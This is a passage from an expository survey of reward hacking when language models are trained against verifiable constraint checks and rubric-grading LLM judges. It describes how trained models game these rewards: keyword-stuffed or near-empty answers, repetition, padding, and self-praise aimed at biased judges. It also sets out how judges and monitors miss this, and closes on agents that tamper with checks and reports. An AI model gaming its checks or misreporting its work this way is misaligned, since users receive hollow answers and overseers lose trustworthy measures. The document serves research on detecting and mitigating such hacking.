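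## Checking constraints with a program

A program that counts words returns the same number no matter how friendly the answer is. This avoids many of the problems with human raters, but only for the parts of an instruction that a program can check.

### From benchmark to reward

The most popular test of this kind is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It covers 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. To make the prompts, the researchers added one to three constraints to a basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited each prompt by hand. In one of the 541 prompts, the model must repeat the request word for word and then suggest a funny name for a new time zone.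 The program can check whether the model repeated the request, but not whether the name is funny.

Even checkable constraints have borderline cases. If a prompt requires a particular postscript and the model puts it in bold, a simple text search fails the answer because of the extra asterisks. IFEval therefore has a strict score, based on the answer as written, and a loose score, based on eight versions of it. These versions leave out formatting marks, the first line, the last line or some combination of the three, and the answer passes if any version meets the constraint. However, the loose score can also pass an answer that is too long, because removing the first line can bring it under the limit.

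By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. They built a harder benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new types and 300 prompts, mostly based on real requests from chatbot users. One constraint limits how often any word can appear, and another requires two statements for every question. Leading models at the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. Scores have since risen a lot, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 83.13%.

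The same programs can supply a training reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the objective of RLHF, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a program. An answer earns 10 points if it passes the program's check and 0 otherwise. About half of the 30,000 training prompts were maths problems, and the rest combined ordinary requests with IFEval constraints. The reward covers much more of the intent in maths, where a correct final answer is most of what the user wants. For the other prompts, an answer only has to meet the constraints to earn the points.

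Pyatkin and colleagues extended this by putting up to six constraints in a prompt, adding 29 new types for training and rewarding each constraint separately. They trained a version of Tülu 3 that had not yet had reinforcement learning, raising its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Within IFBench, scores improved most on constraints on individual words, such as which letter each must start with, rising from 7.0% to 48.1%.

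Developers still use this recipe but differ on whether to give partial credit. *Rufus-Air* (2026) has a language model write a Python check for each constraint and uses an all-or-nothing reward. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward equal to the fraction of constraints met.

Partial credit should reduce the advantage of shortcuts. Suppose a prompt has five constraints, and a full answer meets each one 80% of the time while a near-empty answer meets each one 98% of the time. If the constraints are independent, an all-or-nothing reward averages 0.33 for full answers and 0.90 for near-empty ones. With partial credit, the averages are 0.80 and 0.98. The near-empty answer's advantage shrinks from 0.58 to 0.18, but training can still reinforce near-empty answers.

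### What the developers saw go wrong

Both teams found this problem in their own models. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, average scores across all benchmarks usually fell as training moved the model further from where it started. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 84.8% on IFEval but tended to do worse on other tests. The released version scored 82.4% on IFEval. The team also found over-optimised answers to prompts with constraints in some of the runs that had moved furthest.

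In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues' own training, the prompt described a flower shop and asked how far it should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four unrelated keywords such as "shoulder", and at least five uses of the word "interview". The model never mentioned a price. It repeated the required words in bold over and over, which supplied the length, the keywords and the highlighting.

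The researchers then had GPT-4.1 score answers against each request with its constraints removed. On both benchmarks, the answers from before training scored higher. Training also made answers to ordinary requests worse. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts for length, the win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

To remedy this, they added a general reward model trained on preferences. An answer that earned any reward from the constraint checks gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, which was about average, and lost 0.5 otherwise. This brought the AlpacaEval win rate back to 31.6%, but IFBench reached only 30%, losing about three-quarters of its earlier gain. *Tulu 3* had advised against adding reward-model scores because they made the results noisier, but it tested this on school maths, where the program already checks most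 of what the user wants.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* puts constraint training first because this training can lower scores on ArenaHard, a test of how well answers match human preferences. A later RLHF stage restores the ArenaHard scores and has a negligible effect on the constraint scores. But the constraint scores don't measure how well an answer fulfills the request itself, so they cannot show whether answers to constrained prompts also improved.

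The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* states that using fixed programs instead of a learned reward model avoids reward hacking on long reasoning traces. Fixed programs do remove one source of hacking, because they have no learned preference for length or flattery. But the flower-shop answer still exploited fixed programs, because none of them checked whether it did the task.

### Five small models before and after training

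In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues compared leading models on IFBench and found that those that met more constraints tended to answer the requests less well. Adding a constraint lowered the quality of every model's answers, with the largest drops among the models that met the most constraints. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied to one request with only five numbers, and its quality score fell from 9.33 to 2.00. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone, so it would count that answer as a success.

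They then trained models themselves in five settings: Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They used about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each and a reward equal to the fraction of constraints met. On average, training raised the share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the models met from 26.98% to 44.93%. Quality, as scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

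Before training, the models complied least often with constraints on individual words. Training improved compliance most on these constraints, but it also lowered answer quality the most and made the answers much shorter, as would be expected if full answers fail hard constraints so often that training favors near-empty ones.

One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four but left out the markers. After training, it wrote "!?!? preludes !?!? caprichos !?!? romances !?!? ballads", which passed the check without defining anything.

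Another prompt asked what a Python function did and allowed no word to appear more than five times. The original model explained the function in a few sentences and passed. The trained model answered "config", which also passed. It gained nothing on this prompt by dropping the explanation, but it had probably learned from many other prompts that very short answers rarely break limits on word use.

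### Whether the constraint or the training lowered quality

Some constraints make a good answer impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet. One of Guo and colleagues' training prompts asks which basketball team is based in Plymouth and requires at least two placeholders in square brackets, such as "[author]". A good answer to that question doesn't need placeholders. When an answer gets worse after someone adds a constraint like these, the constraint may be the cause.

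Comparing the same model before and after training largely avoids this problem, but a model may still have to give up some quality to start obeying a difficult constraint. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, answers that failed before training and passed afterwards lost an average of 2.05 points, and some of that loss may have been unavoidable. The 1.26-point loss mentioned earlier can't be explained this way, because those answers already passed before training.

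The judge may also introduce error. Its grading criteria include depth and creativity, and it grades the answer against the request alone, without the constraint. A brief answer can therefore lose marks even if the constraint called for brevity. Comparing scores from before and after training does not fully remove this bias, because training made the answers shorter. For the smallest Qwen3 model without written reasoning, the average length fell from 485 tokens to 152.

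Three other benchmarks, which grade answers against lists of criteria, provide a partial check. On one of them, AdvancedIF, experts wrote the criteria, and an answer must satisfy every criterion to pass. The same small Qwen3 model's pass rate on AdvancedIF fell from 18.1% to 12.4%, while its IFBench score rose from 22.2% to 41.4%. But the 4-billion-parameter model with written reasoning improved on AdvancedIF, from 41.1% to 44.6%. Across all five settings and nine measures, training on the constraint checks improved only 14 of 45 scores. These benchmarks also use language models as graders, so human ratings would strengthen the evidence.

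The evidence is weaker for large models. A stronger model should more often find an answer that meets both the request and the constraints, so shortcuts may help it less. Yoon and colleagues did find the same pattern in three pairs of released OLMo 3 models, where the version trained with reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. But OLMo 3's training also included other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

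### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out what the reward was missing. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y an answer. Ideally, a model would choose the answer that is most probable given both the request and the constraints. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms leaves two terms to maximise:

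log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraints, and the second measures how plausible it is as an answer to the request alone. The reward uses the program's result as a proxy for the first term but has no proxy for the second. "Config" and a proper explanation of the function both meet the word limit, so the first term is the same for both, and only the second could give the explanation a higher score.

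The KL penalty somewhat discourages implausible answers, because it grows when the model makes unlikely answers more common. But Yoon and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001. At that weight, making an answer a million times more probable would add only about 0.014 to the penalty, while meeting every constraint earned a reward of 1.

To measure the missing term, they removed the constraints from the prompt and had the reference policy calculate the probability of each token in an answer. The answer's likelihood score, ℓ, is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. For the small Qwen3 model, training on the constraint checks lowered ℓ from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

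This fits the diagnosis, but likelihood is only a rough guide to quality. A good answer to a strange constraint can also be improbable given the request alone, and a false statement can be very probable if the original model learned it as fact.

### Why rewarding likelihood produced repetition

The simplest fix would be to reward likelihood directly. Yoon and colleagues tried this by giving each answer that met at least one constraint a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ). The small Qwen3 model's likelihood score rose to −0.68, but quality fell to 1.91, even lower than the 2.16 it reached with the constraint checks alone. Its answers grew to an average of 1,677 tokens and became very repetitive, with the share of distinct two-token sequences falling from 71% to 18%.

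The likelihood score had become a second proxy, and the model learned to exploit it too, by repeating itself. Repetition raises the score because a language model assigns a high probability to a phrase that has already appeared a few times. Suppose an ordinary answer has 100 tokens and a score of −1.5. If the model adds 900 tokens of repetition, each with a probability of 90%, the score for the whole answer rises to about −0.24 and the bonus more than triples.

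### Keeping likelihood within a band

Their solution, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards answers for having a normal likelihood, not the highest possible one. It works as follows.

1. Before training, the reference policy answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them.
2. It scores both answers against the request alone. The score of the answer written with the constraints becomes the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the score of the other becomes the upper bound, ℓ₁.
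3. During training, the program calculates r, the fraction of constraints that a new answer meets, and the reference policy calculates the answer's likelihood score, ℓ.
4. The reward then depends on where ℓ falls.

| Likelihood score of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | r |
| Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | r + 0.1 if the answer meets at least one constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

The lower bound encourages the model to answer the request at least as plausibly as it did before training. The upper bound guards against padding, since an answer more predictable than the model's natural reply may be repetitive. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, there is no bonus, and answers earn r up to ℓ₁ and nothing above it.

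Across the five settings, CALIF raised the share of prompts where the models met the constraints from 26.98% to 34.64%, and quality rose slightly from 4.51 to 4.59. CALIF also improved 40 of the 45 scores on the three criteria-based benchmarks. For the prompt about preludes and ballads, the model used the "!?!?" markers and kept the definitions.

CALIF raised compliance less than half as much as training on the constraint checks alone did. Some of the extra gain from the checks alone was worthless, since it came from answers like the list without definitions. Answers that newly passed under CALIF lost only 0.28 points of quality, compared with 2.05 without it. This suggests that a model can obey the constraints without losing much quality, although it may have learned mainly the easier ones under CALIF.

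Results for the small Qwen3 model without written reasoning show what each bound contributes.

| Training reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint checks alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraint checks and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
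| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, near-empty answers reappeared, because they earned the bonus too. Without the upper bound, answers became longer and somewhat worse. The exact position of the bounds mattered less. The results hardly changed when the researchers estimated the bounds from eight answers of each kind and made the band slightly narrower or wider.

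Yoon and colleagues found that even a bonus of 0.001 preserved quality. This is surprising because, in the earlier worked example, a bonus of 0.1 would raise the average reward for full answers only from 0.40 to 0.44, far below the 0.98 for near-empty ones.

Their training algorithm, GRPO, may explain why such a small bonus was enough. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and, in its standard form, rescales the differences between their rewards. If all the answers pass, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and rescaling can make that difference count as much as the difference between passing and failing. With another algorithm, such a small bonus may not be enough.

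### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

A larger KL penalty also protected quality, but it prevented nearly all of the improvement in meeting constraints. Yoon and colleagues trained the small Qwen3 model on the constraint checks alone, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, quality stayed at its starting score of 3.98, but the share of prompts whose constraints the model met rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. With the usual weight of 0.001, that share rose to 41.4%. CALIF reached 28.8% with about the same quality as the run with the strongest penalty.

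The KL penalty discourages any change in the model's probabilities, whether the new answers are better or worse. Suppose a prompt asks for an emoji after every sentence. The model could learn to add emojis to a full explanation, or to write one short sentence with an emoji. A penalty strong enough to stop the second change can also stop the first, because it depends on how much more probable each kind of answer becomes. CALIF's band treats the two changes differently, and it still largely preserved quality when the researchers removed the KL penalty.

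### Trap instructions and a separate intent check

Guo and colleagues, who described the `<<title>>` shortcut, found four common patterns in their models' outputs. The models copied placeholders such as "[name]" without filling them in, wrote list entries with no real content, repeated characters or words to reach a required count, and copied section markers without writing the sections. For a prompt that required four sections, one model produced lines such as "Section 1 starts with 'Section 1'".

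To measure how often this happened, the researchers wrote trap instructions that invited these shortcuts, along with simple rules for recognising them. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions for which the model's answer matches at least one of the four patterns. The traps did not affect the reward. If they had, the model could have learned to avoid those patterns without giving better answers, and the hack rate would no longer have been useful.

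Guo and colleagues tried to reduce hacking with a separate intent check. A language model reads the instruction and the answer and judges whether the answer does what the user wanted, ignoring the surface constraints. An answer earns the reward only if it passes both this check and the constraint checks. They report that the intent check cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run that used only programs for the reward, the rate peaked at 65.74%. Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem in their experiments.

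A judge with 7 billion parameters reduced hacking nearly as well as one with 32 billion. But when the researchers used the smaller judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's average score on 12 general benchmarks fell by about two points, while with the larger judge it stayed about the same.

A model trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high hack rate, while the best model trained with the check scored 87.43%. A developer who compared only these scores would choose the model that hacked more.

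The hack rate is also incomplete, because it counts only patterns that the researchers had already identified. When a prompt asked for a dialogue about technology, one trained model began with "this is a very good way to start a dialogue". A rule that checks for placeholders or repeated words could easily miss such filler.

The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the intent check had more mixed results on another benchmark, FollowBench. Its average score rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, and its score on format instructions rose from 60.7% to 73.3%, but its score on content instructions fell from 57.6% to 48.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model improved slightly on content, so the drop may be a weakness of the smaller model or partly chance.

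Guo and colleagues also removed prompts that were too hard. They had a 32-billion-parameter model try each prompt eight times and kept only those it passed between one and four times. This excluded 10,772 prompts that the model never passed, some of which may have had contradictory constraints. Hard prompts encourage hacking, so the filter should reduce it. Training without the filter lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points, but that test did not measure hacking.

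An intent check and a likelihood band have different weaknesses. Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a bonus for answers that a 30-billion-parameter judge scored above average. For the Tülu 3 model, the judge's bonus led to slightly higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but the model met the constraints on fewer prompts (26.9% against 29.8%). The judge used the same scoring instructions as the final evaluation, which probably helped its quality result. CALIF needs no judge, but it gives a fluent false answer the same bonus as a true one if the original model assigned both the same likelihood. A judge can give the false answer a lower score if it detects the error.

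## Grading against a checklist with a language model

When no program can check what matters, such as whether medical advice is sound, trainers can have a language model grade answers against a rubric written by a person or another language model. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), rubrics improve on a single learned score by letting developers see which criteria an answer failed and choose which qualities to reward.

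### How verdicts become a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical formula. Let w be a criterion's weight, and let g be 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe something undesirable have negative weights. Then

reward = [Σ w × g for positive criteria + Σ |w| × (1 − g) for negative criteria] / Σ |w|.

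A rubric for the building manager's summary might have three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that smoke alarms are missing on the third floor | 5 |
| Gives 2 June as the date of the next inspection | 3 |
| Contains a false statement | −2 |

An answer that gives the date, omits the alarms and contains nothing false scores (0 + 3 + 2) / 10, or 0.5. An answer that includes both facts but invents a gas leak scores (5 + 3 + 0) / 10, or 0.8. The second answer scores higher even though its false claim could cause people to evacuate the building.

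Such a reward can fail in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit or underweight something important, so that even a perfect judge would reward the wrong answer. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to tell these failures apart.

### When the judge is wrong

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on medical and science questions with rubrics from the public dataset RubricHub. In each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On answers the model gave before this training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92%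 of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

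Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself show that the model got worse, because the judge's mistakes also become a larger share of new credits when the model runs out of real improvements. Other measurements show that the medical model did get worse. Its reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then fell to 0.36 while the weak judge's scores kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were no safer,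 as their exploitation rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The researchers used language models to explain and classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. The table illustrates their three types of error with the manager's summary.

| Judge's error | Example criterion | Answer it wrongly credits | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | Says that smoke alarms are missing and when the manager will replace them | "Smoke alarms are missing on the third floor." | 36.0% |
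| Treating implied content as stated | Tells tenants not to use the lift | "The inspector found the lift unsafe." | 34.6% |
| Matching too loosely, for instance on topic alone | Says that the lift is closed until 14 March | "The report covers the condition of the lift." | 29.4% |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Better wording may therefore help both judges. For example, if the first criterion were split in two, a judge could no longer mark the whole criterion as met when the response satisfies only one part.

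### A stopping signal from the model itself

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalisation gap, a measure that doesn't require a judge. It compares how the policy writes when it is given the rubric and when it is not.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability of the tokens in those answers, with the rubric still in the prompt.
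3. Calculate it again for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all the answers.

If a typical token has a probability of 60% with the rubric and 30% without it, the gap is log(0.30 / 0.60), or about −0.69. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 45%, the gap narrows to about −0.29. A gap near zero means the policy writes much the same answers with or without the rubric.

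In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's scores could not be used to find that peak, because they were highest at or near the end of training. Stopping at the right time helped only modestly, however. Across three model sizes, stopping when the gap was narrowest lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's reward, while following the weak judge's scores lost between 0.45 and 1.81.

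The gap is also measured against the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though by then the model's answers had become worse in ways the rubric didn't measure.

### When the rubric leaves something out

None of the three criteria in the rubric above is about the lift, so an answer that doesn't warn tenants the lift is unsafe could still get full marks, even from a judge that makes no mistakes.

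Mahmoud and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in that medical run. The panel of three models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

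The instructions for judging without the rubric affect how strong the 78.4% is as evidence. They required judges to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. This preference is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar test with a different model and two other judges. In medicine, one judge chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, the judges disagreed, with one choosing the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. For writing tasks, both nearly always chose the trained model's answer. The evidence that rubric training makes answers worse is therefore strongest in medicine.

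Most criteria in these rubrics reward an answer for containing something. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 medical criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a feature of style, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but an answer can mislead or bore a reader in too many ways to list.

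The changes during training matched this imbalance. The share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for criteria requiring safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations don't prove the imbalance caused the decline.

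Generated rubrics can also penalize honest responses. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence didn't support a definite answer, but a false, definite answer scored 64 points higher than an honest one. The manager's program had the same fault when it rewarded an agent for inventing an inspection date.

### When easy points make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up the criteria causes much of the harm, even if the criteria are good. In a weighted sum, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy advice. A trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in verbose text.

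Across the medical tests, training a 4-billion-parameter model raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and grading them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A team can run the same test on its own rubrics with some extra grading.

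They then grouped the criteria, without changing their wording, so that a group earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0, which recovers about a third of the loss. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing. Adding up the criteria therefore explains part of the loss, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics omit important things, could account for much of the rest.

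### Biases that the rubric never mentions

LLM judges, like human raters, can give higher scores for traits unrelated to the criteria. In real training, several biases usually act at once, and nobody has a perfect measure of quality to compare with the judge's score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced one known bias at a time. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular layout.

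A 4-billion-parameter model trained with each bias on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and one for medicine, learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. Blessings became common at about step 68 on the medical prompts, but self-praise did not become common until about step 478 on the instruction-following prompts.

The difference seems to depend on how often a feature already appears in good answers. When a feature is common in good answers, training that reinforces those answers also reinforces the feature. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so the model had fewer chances to learn that praise earned a bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule. But if this explanation is right, a judge's bias toward length or tidy formatting should be among the first that a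 model learns to exploit, because good answers are often long and tidy.

The damage depended on the planted bias. Training on medical prompts without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for certain words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1.

The researchers also built an agent that searched the training records for the step where hacking began. It saw the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, but not the planted bias. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. This is compatible with Moya and colleagues' argument that hacking cannot be detected from a log alone, because the agent also used prior knowledge of what a suspicious answer looks like. The agent could still miss a shortcut that looks like good work,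 such as a plausible false claim.

### Rewarding a different part of the rubric at each step

A fixed rubric lets a model learn one template that satisfies generic criteria such as "well-organized" on thousands of prompts. *Rubric Dropout* makes such a template less reliable by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. It grades all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria because the training algorithm compares those answers with one another.

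For an 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave it late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the score to 27.7%, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything important.

In medicine, dropout hardly changed the best score reached during training (31.2% without it and 31.5% with it), so it mainly slows the later decline. A team that already stops training near the peak would gain much less. The medical results are also noisy. In the one setting that the researchers repeated, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2% in one run with dropout and 23.1% in another, against 23.2% without it. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, though it too comes from a single run.

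Random dropping works less well when a rubric's criteria overlap. If two criteria both reward a numbered list and one is dropped, the other still rewards the same template. The researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together, which added 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Attacking the rubric before the model does

Dropout cannot add a missing criterion. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training begins. In their example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

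RubricArmor automatically searches for answers that pass every criterion in a rubric despite a serious defect. An attacking model tries to write one. If the answer passes and a second judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

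The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.09% of the time, counting ties as half. The best competing method reached 73.97%, and rubrics written in a single attempt reached 70.11%. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria. Writing an actual bad answer was important, because asking the model just to describe possible defects raised accuracy only to 71.69%.

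The researchers then trained three models on these rubrics and on rubrics from four other methods. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often by a small margin. For example, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.93% to 33.64%, while the best competitor reached 32.38%. These benchmarks measure general quality and do not directly show whether the models hacked less. The method also needs many model calls for each rubric. In the main experiments, one model served as the attacker, the second judge, the repairer and the reviewer, so a defect that this model cannot detect would survive every round.

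### Making padding expensive

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious remedy for padding by adding two criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model and medical dataset as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 judged the trained model's answers better than the original model's only 3.1% of the time after training on the ordinary rubrics, and 4.3% of the time after training with the extra criteria.

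The reward formula may explain why adding two criteria did so little. The medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, so two more carry little weight. The new criteria are also all or nothing, so an answer that fails the first because of one unnecessary sentence loses nothing more by adding twenty others.

Ryu and colleagues' own reward, FORK, counts sentences instead. It combines recall, the usual weighted share of criteria met, with precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Each criterion has one credit to divide among the sentences that address it, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the judge. In the simplest version, the reward is

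2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An answer that meets 80% of the criteria with only 20% useful sentences earns 0.32, while one with 60% on both measures earns 0.60.

With this reward, the trained model beat the original 68.0% of the time. Its answers were about 1.5 times as long as the original's, compared with 3.8 times under the ordinary reward. Recall was only slightly lower, at 32.5% against 35.7%. In science, a version that gave recall more weight raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

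The judge for these comparisons used the same instructions for counting false claims as Mahmoud and colleagues, so the test favours what FORK rewards. But with a different set of instructions, the medical win rate was even higher, at 84.8%. A much simpler reward, in which the judge just compared each answer with the original model's, reached 65.4% on the main test. Its recall was only 27.5%, so FORK's main advantage over it was covering more of the rubric.

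FORK still depends on a good rubric. In the three-criterion example, a sentence warning tenants about the lift would count as padding, because no criterion mentions the lift. A team should therefore fix its rubrics before using this reward.

### Whether a panel of models can stand in for people

Nearly all of these results rely on language models to judge other language models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts and a similar number from science experts. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies passes and how well it identifies failures. A score of 100 would mean perfect agreement.

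| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The researchers say the panel's scores fall within the range of agreement that other studies report between human experts. This supports using the panel to check the weak judge. However, the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. The panel rejects 15–21% of the criteria that the strong judge newly credits, and the table gives little reason to assume that the panel is right about them.

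A panel of three models is also less reassuring than three independent people. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, which could mean that they are usually right or that they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested for shared mistakes in nine models from seven families, mainly on questions about whether one statement follows from another. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The best single model did at least as well as the whole panel. *Nine Judges* did not test medical rubrics, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors in rubric grading too, even between different kinds of judge from different companies.

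Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a conservative lower bound because all three panel members must reject a criterion. That holds if the panel errs mostly by being too lenient, since it would then miss some exploitation. But the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tended to give lower grades than human raters. If the panel is also too strict, an expert would have credited some of the criteria it counted as exploited.

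A panel is most useful for comparing training runs, because a constant bias affects them all in the same way. It is less reliable for deciding how often a model hacks or whether a rubric covers what people care about. For those questions, a team needs people to grade a sample of answers, including some on which the panel was unanimous. The sample should come from late in training, because the experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' check graded answers from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained for hundreds of steps against a rubric judge.

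## Agents that pass their tests without doing the task

A model that writes a single answer can affect its grade only through that answer. An agent that can open files, run commands and send messages can also change a check's inputs and write the report that people read instead of checking the work.

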